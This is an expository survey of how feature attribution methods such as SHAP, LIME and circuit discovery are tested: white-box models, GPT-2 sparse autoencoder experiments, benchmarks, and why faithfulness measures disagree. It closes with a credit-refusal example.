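In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) took wⱼxⱼ as the true score of feature j. They also tested naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Its log odds are also a sum with a term for each feature, and they took that term as the feature's true score. The term is the logarithm of how many times likelier the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

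They then explained both models' log odds on 20 tabular datasets with LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. The table gives the average rank correlation between the explanations and the true scores, ignoring signs, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
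| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

These correlations are low for such simple models, and they varied a lot between datasets. For logistic regression, SHAP's correlation was 0.90 on a banknote dataset and −0.30 on an insurance dataset.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the true scores and SHAP use different reference points. The true score, wⱼxⱼ, measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, while SHAP measures it relative to the average. In one of Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' examples, a logistic regression gives a weight of 0.422 to each of two yes-or-no features. If only the first is present, the true scores are 0.422 and 0. But if all four combinations are equally common, the exact SHAP scores are 0.211 and −0.211, because the absence of the second feature lowers the log odds compared with the average. Both sets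 of scores are correct for their reference points, but they rank the features differently by magnitude, since the SHAP scores tie.

Feature scaling also affected the correlations. Standardising gives every numerical feature a mean of zero, so the two reference points coincide. Scaling the features to run from 0 to 1 separates them. For logistic regression, this cut the correlation from 0.55 to 0.17 for local permutation and from 0.50 to 0.15 for LIME, although the models predicted about as well as before. SHAP stayed at 0.40, so the reference point can't explain all the results. For a model that only adds up separate effects, the formulas for local permutation and exact SHAP give scores of the same size, so the gap between the two methods must come from how the software computed the scores, for example from the rows it used as a reference.

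All of this concerns local scores. The correct global ranking for a linear model with independent features is easy to calculate from the earlier formula for mean absolute SHAP. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to tests that use one set of weights as the truth for every example, since a local explanation should change with the example. This objection doesn't apply to a global ranking, which is supposed to be the same for every example. They also object that a test comparing only the order of the features gives the same result whether the true weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, and this does apply to global rankings.

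Known models don't have to be linear. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) uses models that add up separate terms, some curved and some involving several features, and matches each term to the corresponding part of the explanation.

### Data with two known groups

If a model is too complex to read, researchers can simulate data in which they know which features matter. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, tested Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) this way. GAM produces several feature rankings instead of one. It converts each local explanation into percentages, ignoring signs, and groups explanations that rank the features similarly. It represents each group by its most central explanation and reports how many examples the group contains.

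Ibrahim and colleagues simulated two groups of examples with two features, A and B. In one group, A is below 1 for one class and above 1 for the other, while B is random between 0 and 2. In the other group, B is below 4 for one class and above 4 for the other, while A is random between 3 and 5. They trained a small neural network that classified the examples with 99% accuracy, then applied GAM to LIME explanations of 2,000 test examples, half from each group. GAM found one group of 953 in which A had 93% of the importance, and another of 1,047 in which B had 95%. If every example matched its group's central explanation, averaging over all the examples would give about 47% for A and 53% for B, which describes neither group. When A was the predictive feature for three-quarters of the examples, GAM put 72% of them in the group dominated by A.

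The match was worse with other local explanations. With Integrated Gradients, GAM split the balanced data into groups of 610 and 1,390. With DeepLIFT, the groups and scores varied greatly depending on the baseline.

The simulation fixes how the features relate to the classes, but the network may use them differently, so this result doesn't show that LIME was right and the other two were wrong. The network also has to distinguish the two groups, and it can do this from either feature, since both are at most 2 in one group and at least 3 in the other. B could therefore affect the network's predictions even in the group where it is unrelated to the class.

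Ibrahim and colleagues also compared GAM's explanation of a network that classified iris flowers with the weights of a separate logistic regression. The two mostly agreed, but for one species, petal length had the largest weight in the regression and only 3% of the importance in the explanation of the network. The explanation might be wrong, or the two models might use different features, which Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

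### The blame problem

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this difficulty the blame problem. When an explanation does badly on a test, the model may be at fault rather than the explanation. In one example, LIME marks a bird's body as important in a photograph, but the network still predicts a bird after a tester blanks out the body. This lowers LIME's score on a removal test, even though the network's response to such a strange picture may be unreliable. Retraining the network avoids strange inputs but replaces the model that LIME explained. With simulated data, as described above, nobody has shown that the model learned the intended rule.

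Akhavan Rahnama argues that when an explanation doesn't match the true scores of a known model, the model isn't at fault, since the true scores come from the same model that the explanation describes. But the disagreement over zero and the average shows that the test can still be at fault, so a mismatch doesn't automatically discredit the explanation. A match doesn't guarantee that the method will work on other models, since a method that explains logistic regression well may fail on a neural network. Each new kind of model also needs its own definition of a true score.

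### Switching features on and off inside GPT-2

For a large neural network, experiments on the network itself come closest to providing a known answer to check scores against. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran such experiments on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that predicts the next word of a text.

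GPT-2 processes a text in layers, and each layer represents every word as a list of numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a much larger dictionary, then converts it back. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 features for the seventh layer.

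Xie and Al-Moubayed used SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on each sentence and record how active every feature is at the last word.
2. Train two classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment from these activations. One is a logistic regression on all the features, with 76% accuracy. The other is a small neural network on 116 features, with 74%.
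3. Compute SHAP scores for each probe on 2,000 new sentences and average them, keeping the signs.
4. Change one feature inside GPT-2 and measure how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

The 116 features are those that had a non-zero weight in the logistic regression and were active in at least 5% of a separate set of sentences. Ablation sets a feature to zero, while steering adds an amount that depends on how active the feature usually is. Both are compared with a run in which the autoencoder rewrites the activations without changing any feature, so its errors don't count as effects.

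The table shows the rank correlations between the global scores and the effects of steering at the last word, for all 116 features. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
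| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Input × gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Global SHAP therefore gave only a weak indication of which features had large effects. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every word instead of only the last, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.21, and only the one for logistic regression remained significant. Small samples were unreliable. For logistic regression, the first random draw of 20 features gave a correlation of −0.08, while ten such draws averaged 0.26.

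For the neural network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient agreed with each other much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

The blame problem applies here too, because the SHAP scores explain the probes, while the experiments measure GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this deliberately to find out whether the scores identify features that matter to the language model. But a probe can use a feature to recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. In that case, the SHAP scores would be accurate for the probe but still fail the test.

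### Why the direction may have been lost

The result for direction has a more specific problem. Signed SHAP scores tend to cancel when averaged, and for logistic regression the average is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j^{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{reference}})$$

The first mean comes from the 2,000 explained sentences and the second from 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the means is mostly due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the explained sentences. If its average in the reference sentences is 0.45, its global score is 0.10. If another sample of reference sentences averages 0.55, the score becomes −0.10, even though the feature hasn't changed.

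Exact SHAP scores cancel in this way for any model, because swapping an example with its reference reverses every score. Global SHAP's failure to predict direction is therefore unsurprising. The probe's weights, whose signs don't depend on the reference sample, had a correlation of 0.41. The size of the average also depends partly on chance, so mean absolute SHAP, which Xie and Al-Moubayed didn't test, may achieve higher correlations than 0.26 and 0.28.

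### Local scores against averaged ones

In a separate experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether a sentence's own SHAP scores predict the effects of ablating features in that sentence better than the global scores do. For each of 100 sentences, they ablated each of the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, then correlated the effects with both sets of scores.

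This comparison gives local scores a trivial advantage because they reflect which features are active in a sentence. An average sentence activates only about 23 of the 116 features, and ablating a feature that is already at zero does nothing. The features ranked highest by global scores are often inactive in a particular sentence and so have no effect there. To remove this advantage, Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis using only the active features.

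| Probe | Features | Size: local | Size: global | Direction: local | Direction: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Logistic regression | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | All candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Across all candidates, local scores were far better than global scores at predicting the size of the effects. Among active features, the global scores did about as well for logistic regression, where the difference wasn't significant, and clearly better for the neural network. Averaging may therefore preserve information about which features usually matter, while a single sentence's scores are noisier. The local scores did contain some information beyond how active each feature was, since they still had correlations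 of 0.18 and 0.15 with effect size after adjusting for activity.

Among active features, local scores still matched the direction of effects better than global scores did. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction in individual sentences. But the local correlations are only 0.14 and 0.09, and much of the gap arises because the global correlations are negative. All 100 sentences used the same global scores, so if chance gave some influential features the wrong sign, the same error made averaging look worse in every sentence where those features appeared. The very small p-values don't account for this. Repeating the experiment with new reference sentences would show how much of the gap remains.

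### Adding and deleting a sentiment word

Ordinary sentences don't show which features ought to matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral ones. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the measurement worked, though imperfectly.

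They then checked whether the SHAP scores could distinguish randomly chosen features from those whose activation changed. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for loan defaults, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Edit | Local SHAP | Global SHAP | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deletion | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

SHAP was much better than guessing for insertions but hardly better for deletions. Local SHAP scores also correlated more strongly with the features' measured contributions to the edit for insertions (0.54) than for deletions (0.25).

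Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to stand out. Another, simpler reason may be that they scored the edited sentence, in which the features that responded to the deleted word may no longer be active. The insertions were very similar. Global SHAP gives the same scores for every sentence, so it can reach 0.792 only if the added clauses tend to change the same features. Insertions with more varied wording and positions would be worth testing.

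The study covers one task and one layer of a small model, using one autoencoder and measuring sentiment with two words. The methods carry over to larger models more readily than the numerical results do.

### Choosing parts of a language model by their average score

Researchers also average attribution scores to find circuits, which are small sets of a language model's parts that account for most of its performance on a task. The parts may be attention heads (which move information between words), MLP blocks (which process the information at each word), or the connections between them. Researchers typically pair each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. They estimate how much the output would change if one part took its value from the altered prompt, average these estimates over many pairs, and keep the parts with the largest averages.

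The test replaces everything outside the circuit with values from the altered prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if this leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies the procedure to models of protein sequences, averaging scores over 500 pairs and enlarging each circuit until it recovers 85% of the original behaviour. This test removes the bottom of the ranking and checks whether the top is enough, whereas tests that remove input features in ranked order usually start at the top.

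The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, compares methods of finding circuits on the same tasks. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer to the altered prompt, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1.

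Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits from 0.1% of the model up to the whole model, and summarise it in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so it is highest for methods that find the parts that help with the task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a method does well on it only if it also finds the parts that hurt. If a circuit leaves out harmful parts and reaches a faithfulness of 1.3, CPR counts the full 1.3, while CMD counts an error of 0.3. Choosing between them is like choosing between measuring importance to performance and importance to predictions.

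The table gives some of the CMD results, where lower is better. The names task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". The last column, where higher is better, shows how well each method's scores separate a known circuit's connections from the rest in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use that circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit (AUROC) |
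|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Measuring each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Estimate from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Estimate from several gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Averaged scores can select parts that reproduce a model's behaviour. EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' method of estimating from several gradients, was the best overall.

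On Qwen-2.5 and the known circuit, measuring each connection's effect directly did worse than estimating it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for direct measurement, which is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. Connections may be able to substitute for each other, like "refund" and "reimburse" in the earlier complaint classifier. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) tries to correct for this within attention by estimating the effects of joint removal. A direct measurement is therefore reliable for checking scores only when they are meant to predict the effect of the same intervention.

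In the same benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better for locating concepts inside a model than the original numbers in its layers. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting the rankings of GPT-2's features.

### One average for many prompts

A circuit can pass these tests on average and still not describe how the model handles a particular prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 Small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Averaging over both groups mixes two circuits, and a new template might use a third. In one case, the researchers replaced values in a circuit found from another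 sentence to encourage a plural verb, but the change encouraged a singular one.

However, different circuits don't always perform different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models by removing connections one at a time, and the circuits for common and rare words looked different. But the circuits worked about as well on each other's words, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Both this finding and Wu and colleagues' could be right, because Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure rather than the vocabulary. Testing each circuit on the other prompts can show whether circuits that look different also compute different things.

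The way a circuit is tested can greatly affect its score. Some evaluations keep all of a selected part's outgoing connections, even those the method did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Dividing the circuit's change in output by the full model's can also distort faithfulness scores for single prompts. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the outputs differ by only 0.2 and a perfect match would score 1. Wu and colleagues traced most of the extremely bad scores for individual prompts to this division.

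The aggregation function matters inside language models too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings of the same fact, then combines the remaining scores with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} s_p^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here s_p is a feature's score on phrasing p and m is the number of phrasings. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the other three. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = ½, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, which favours the feature that recurs. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, which favours the feature with a single strong effect.

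In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a vote instead of an average. They selected the top 10% of a model's parts for each of 1,000 examples, then kept the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They set these parts to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. For most of their six tasks, zeroing the selected parts reduced accuracy more.

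They also tested whether a circuit was specific to its task by comparing the damage from removing it with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. The table gives results for EAP-IG across five models.

| | Heads and blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

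The circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent between examples but almost useless for telling tasks apart, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Removing the circuit for an unrelated task did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own circuit. The circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but left out most of what the model used on any one example. Sparse autoencoder features in one model behaved much like neurons.

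Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with another attribution method. Its scores and EAP-IG's for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

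## Why do sound measures and tests disagree, and how should one choose?

Two attribution methods can rank the parts of a model very differently even if neither contains an error, because they may measure different things. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts common importance measures by how they fill in missing features, by whether they track predictions, the variance of predictions or the loss, and by how much of an interaction they credit to each feature. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to explain why measures disagree and to divide the data into regions where they agree.

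### How much of an interaction belongs to each feature?

The framework starts from functional ANOVA, a way of writing any model as a sum of separate and joint effects:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

Here f_∅ is the average prediction, and the main effect fᵢ is how far the expected prediction moves from that average when only feature i is known. The joint effect f_ij is how much further it moves when both i and j are known, beyond the sum of their main effects. Larger groups of features can have joint effects too.

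In the toy income model, the average prediction is 30. The main effect of education is +10 with a degree and −10 without one, and the main effect of work is +5 for full-time and −5 for part-time. The joint effect is +5 for people with both a degree and a full-time job and for people with neither, and −5 for everyone else. The prediction for someone with both is 30 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 50.

Any score for a single feature has to deal with the joint effects somehow. With S standing for a group of features that includes i, the score is

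$$\phi_i = f_i + \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} w_S\, f_S$$

The pure effect sets every weight w_S to 0, which leaves out joint effects. The full effect sets every weight to 1, so each feature gets all of every joint effect that includes it. SHAP sets each weight to 1/|S|, which divides each joint effect equally among its features.

This explains an odd score in the toy model, where full-time work scored +2.5 for a person without a degree even though switching to part-time work would leave that person's prediction at 20. The main effect is +5 and the joint effect is −5, so the pure effect is +5, the SHAP score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the full effect is 0.

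The choice between pure, SHAP and full effects can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it lowered the sentiment score on its own. Its SHAP and full effects were positive because they also included its positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

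The table shows how the framework classifies some common measures. Sobol' indices are a standard statistical tool for dividing up the variance of a model's output.

| Measure | Replacement | What it tracks | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Marginal or conditional | One prediction | Equal shares |
| First-order Sobol' index | Marginal | Variance of predictions | None |
| Total Sobol' index | Marginal | Variance of predictions | In full |
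| SAGE | Conditional in theory, marginal in practice | Loss | Equal shares |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Loss | In full |
| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional | Loss | In full |

Permutation importance fits the framework only approximately, because the framework, like SAGE, averages predictions before computing the loss. In the earlier model x₁ + x₂, the harmful feature x₂ has a full effect of −1 under the framework but a permutation importance of 0. The framework also doesn't fully cover LIME, which weights examples by distance.

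### A correct ranking that fails a removal test

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a model of four features:

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

X₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₄ is normally distributed with mean X₃ and variance 1, so X₃ and X₄ are correlated, but the other features are independent.

With marginal replacement, X₁ and X₂ have no main effects, because the expected value of 3X₁X₂ is 0 unless both are known. SHAP gives each feature half of the joint effect, or 1.5x₁x₂. The average absolute value of X₁ is about 0.80, so mean absolute SHAP is 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20 for both features. The SHAP value for X₄ is 2x₄, which has an average absolute value of 2.33, so X₄ ranks first.

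We can test this ranking by removing one feature at a time, averaging the prediction over random values of that feature. Removing X₁ eliminates the whole 3x₁x₂ term and changes the prediction by 2.39 on average, compared with 2.33 for X₄. X₁ ranks slightly above X₄, so the SHAP ranking fails the test, although both calculations are correct. They disagree because SHAP splits the joint effect between the two features that produce it, while removing either feature eliminates the whole effect.

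The table gives the average size of each feature's effect for both kinds of replacement.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone, marginal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| SHAP, marginal | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Removing the feature, marginal | 2.39 | 2.39 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Feature alone, conditional | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| SHAP, conditional | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 2.10 |
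| Removing the feature, conditional | 2.39 | 2.39 | 0.45 | 1.60 |

Conditional replacement changes the results most for X₃. Knowing only that X₃ is 1 raises the expected prediction by 3, because it also raises the expected value of X₄ from 0 to 1. Once X₄ is known, removing X₃ has little effect, because X₃ can be partly inferred from X₄. SHAP therefore ranks X₃ last with marginal replacement but second with conditional replacement.

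Herbinger and colleagues proved that these are the only two sources of disagreement within the framework. If two measures track the same quantity and use the same replacement, any difference between them comes from interactions. If two measures treat interactions the same way, any difference between marginal and conditional replacement comes from dependence between features.

Some tests assume that such differences don't exist. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that if one feature has a larger attribution score than another, changing the first should move the prediction more than changing the second by the same amount. In the four-feature model, suppose x₁ = 0.1 and the other features are all 1. SHAP with marginal replacement gives X₄ a score of 2 and X₁ a score of 0.15. But raising X₁ by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.3, while raising X₄ by 0.1 raises it by only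 0.2. The test would count this as a failure, even though SHAP isn't designed to measure the effect of a small change.

One alternative is to report a feature's separate and joint roles instead of combining them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes a method that takes the examples a classifier gets right and tests them twice, once with every feature except one shuffled and once with only that feature shuffled. For some examples, the classifier needs only the one feature. For others, it needs only the remaining features, can use either, or needs both. The paper extends this to single predictions without using labels. Two results per feature are harder to rank than one, but they show whether a feature matters only in combination with others.

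### Separate and joint effects can cancel

Main and joint effects can also cancel within a single SHAP score. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives the example f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the joint effect is −0.4, so its SHAP score is 0, even though removing x₁ would change the prediction by 0.4.

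A plot of everyone's scores would show that x₁ matters, but a reader who sees only this person's explanation would conclude that it doesn't.

This cancellation also lowers mean absolute SHAP, because it happens before the absolute value is taken. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each main and joint effect first and then adding the shares. If the two features in their example are independent and normally distributed, this raises the global score of each from 0.93 to 1.43. But it wouldn't change the scores of X₁ and X₂ in the four-feature model, which have no main effects to cancel, so their scores would still be half the effect of removing either feature.

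### Splitting the data until the measures agree

If interactions cause the disagreement, we can split the examples into groups within which the features don't interact. When X₂ is 1, the four-feature model becomes 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄, and when X₂ is −1, it becomes −3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄. Neither formula contains an interaction, so within each group, X₁ has the same effect whether we measure it alone, with SHAP or by removing it. Splitting again by X₃ also removes the dependence between X₃ and X₄.

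In each of the four resulting groups, every measure in the table gives 2.39 for X₁, 1.60 for X₄ and 0 for the other two features. X₁ therefore ranks first, whereas mean absolute SHAP over the whole dataset put X₄ first. The global ranking wasn't wrong, but part of X₄'s variation was the difference between people with X₃ = 1 and people with X₃ = −1, which no longer counts within the groups. X₂ and X₃ score 0 only because they are constant within each group. Someone looking at a single regional chart might conclude that X₂ has no effect, although switching it would change the prediction by 4.79 on average.

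GRANITE finds such regions automatically. The user chooses two measures, φ₁ and φ₂, and GRANITE computes their disagreement in a region Ω:

$$R(\Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\Bigl[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The function ℓ is usually the square or the absolute value. GRANITE evaluates up to 40 splits per feature, applies the split that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats this within each part. It then undoes splits that reduced the disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

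Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models that predicted hourly bike rentals from ten features, such as hour, temperature and year. They chose the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained for a gradient boosting model. An individual curve shows how one prediction changes as a feature changes, and a partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

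| Measures compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves and partial dependence | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Loss with one feature removed and with it alone | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Average curves, conditional and marginal | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Permutation importance, conditional and marginal | 26 | 6 | 3 |

Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. GRANITE chooses its splits to reduce this disagreement, so the results show that the splits also reduce it on new data, but not that regional explanations help people understand a model.

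The regions showed that predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. An average over all days blurs these two patterns, a problem that *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls aggregation bias. No feature mattered much early in the morning. Later in the day, year mattered more than temperature on working days and less on other days.

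Using separate regions makes the explanation more complicated. With ten features, eight regions would need 80 bars instead of ten. The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, because a gradual change may need many regions. The regions also depend on which measures the user wants to reconcile. For the bike data, GRANITE split by working day and hour to reduce interactions, but by hour and temperature to reduce the effect of dependence between features.

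Leaving some interactions in place can reduce the number of regions. When Herbinger and colleagues allowed joint effects of two features to remain, GRANITE split the bike data only by working day. This gives one plot of the joint effect of hour and temperature for working days and another for non-working days.

### Tests that choose different winners

Tests of explanations disagree for similar reasons. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which the method that ranked first on one faithfulness test often ranked last on another. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can happen with three common tests.

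Infidelity measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input. For features that are either present or absent, the tester removes a random set of features D and compares the sum of their scores with the actual fall in the output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{j \in D}\phi_j - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus D})\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here x_∖D is the input without the features in D, and a lower value is better. The other two tests use only a short list of the highest-scoring features. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when the tester keeps only the listed features, so a small fall is better. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the tester removes only those features, so a large fall is better.

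Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations of the same prediction. The model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. To measure infidelity, the tester removes one feature at a time. For the other two tests, the list contains the two features with the highest scores.

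| Explanation | Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A has a perfect infidelity score because its scores are exactly how much the output falls when each feature is removed alone. But when only its top two features are present, the output is only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency. B does best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. Any two of the tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

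This example depends on interactions between features. If the output were a sum of separate contributions, removing the listed features would subtract the same amount that keeping them adds, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always rank lists in the same order. Scores equal to the true contributions would then do best on all three tests.

The scores that minimize infidelity also depend on which removals the tester makes. In the four-feature model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, setting X₁, X₂ or both to 0 lowers the output by the same amount, 3x₁x₂. If we remove only one feature at a time, the best score for both X₁ and X₂ is 3x₁x₂. If we remove X₁, X₂ and the pair equally often, the best score falls to 2x₁x₂, a compromise between matching the single removals and the joint one. SHAP's 1.5x₁x₂ would be best only if we always removed both. A bad infidelity result may therefore mean only that the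 explanation and the test divide an interaction differently.

### The choices inside a test

Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment is what counts as a good response to each one, such as a large fall in output or a close match with the attribution scores. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

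Putting tests in this form makes small differences easier to see. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both reward a large fall in output and average the results, but comprehensiveness makes one comparison, while AOPC makes a series of them by removing features in order. Faithfulness correlation, like infidelity, compares scores with actual changes, but it uses a correlation instead of an average error. Doubling every score would therefore leave the correlation unchanged but could greatly worsen the infidelity.

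They argue that these tests disagree because faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation describe the model accurately, is incomplete. A list of features doesn't specify whether the prediction depends on those features or whether they are enough to produce it, so each test checks a different claim. If this is right, settling the disagreement requires deciding what the explanation is for rather than finding a more precise measurement.

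The argument is convincing for these eight tests, but they share some features because the framework requires them. It includes only tests that judge an explanation by a fixed model's outputs, so it leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model. People who disagree about whether to judge the existing model or a retrained one may disagree about more than how to complete a definition.

### Reasons for refusing credit

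Credit refusals show how far the purpose of an explanation can settle these choices. US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of SHAP. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and reports the largest contributions.

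Shanklin and colleagues consider an applicant for whom a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log odds of default by a total of 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | SHAP score | Improvement from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
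| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and credit inquiries, though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

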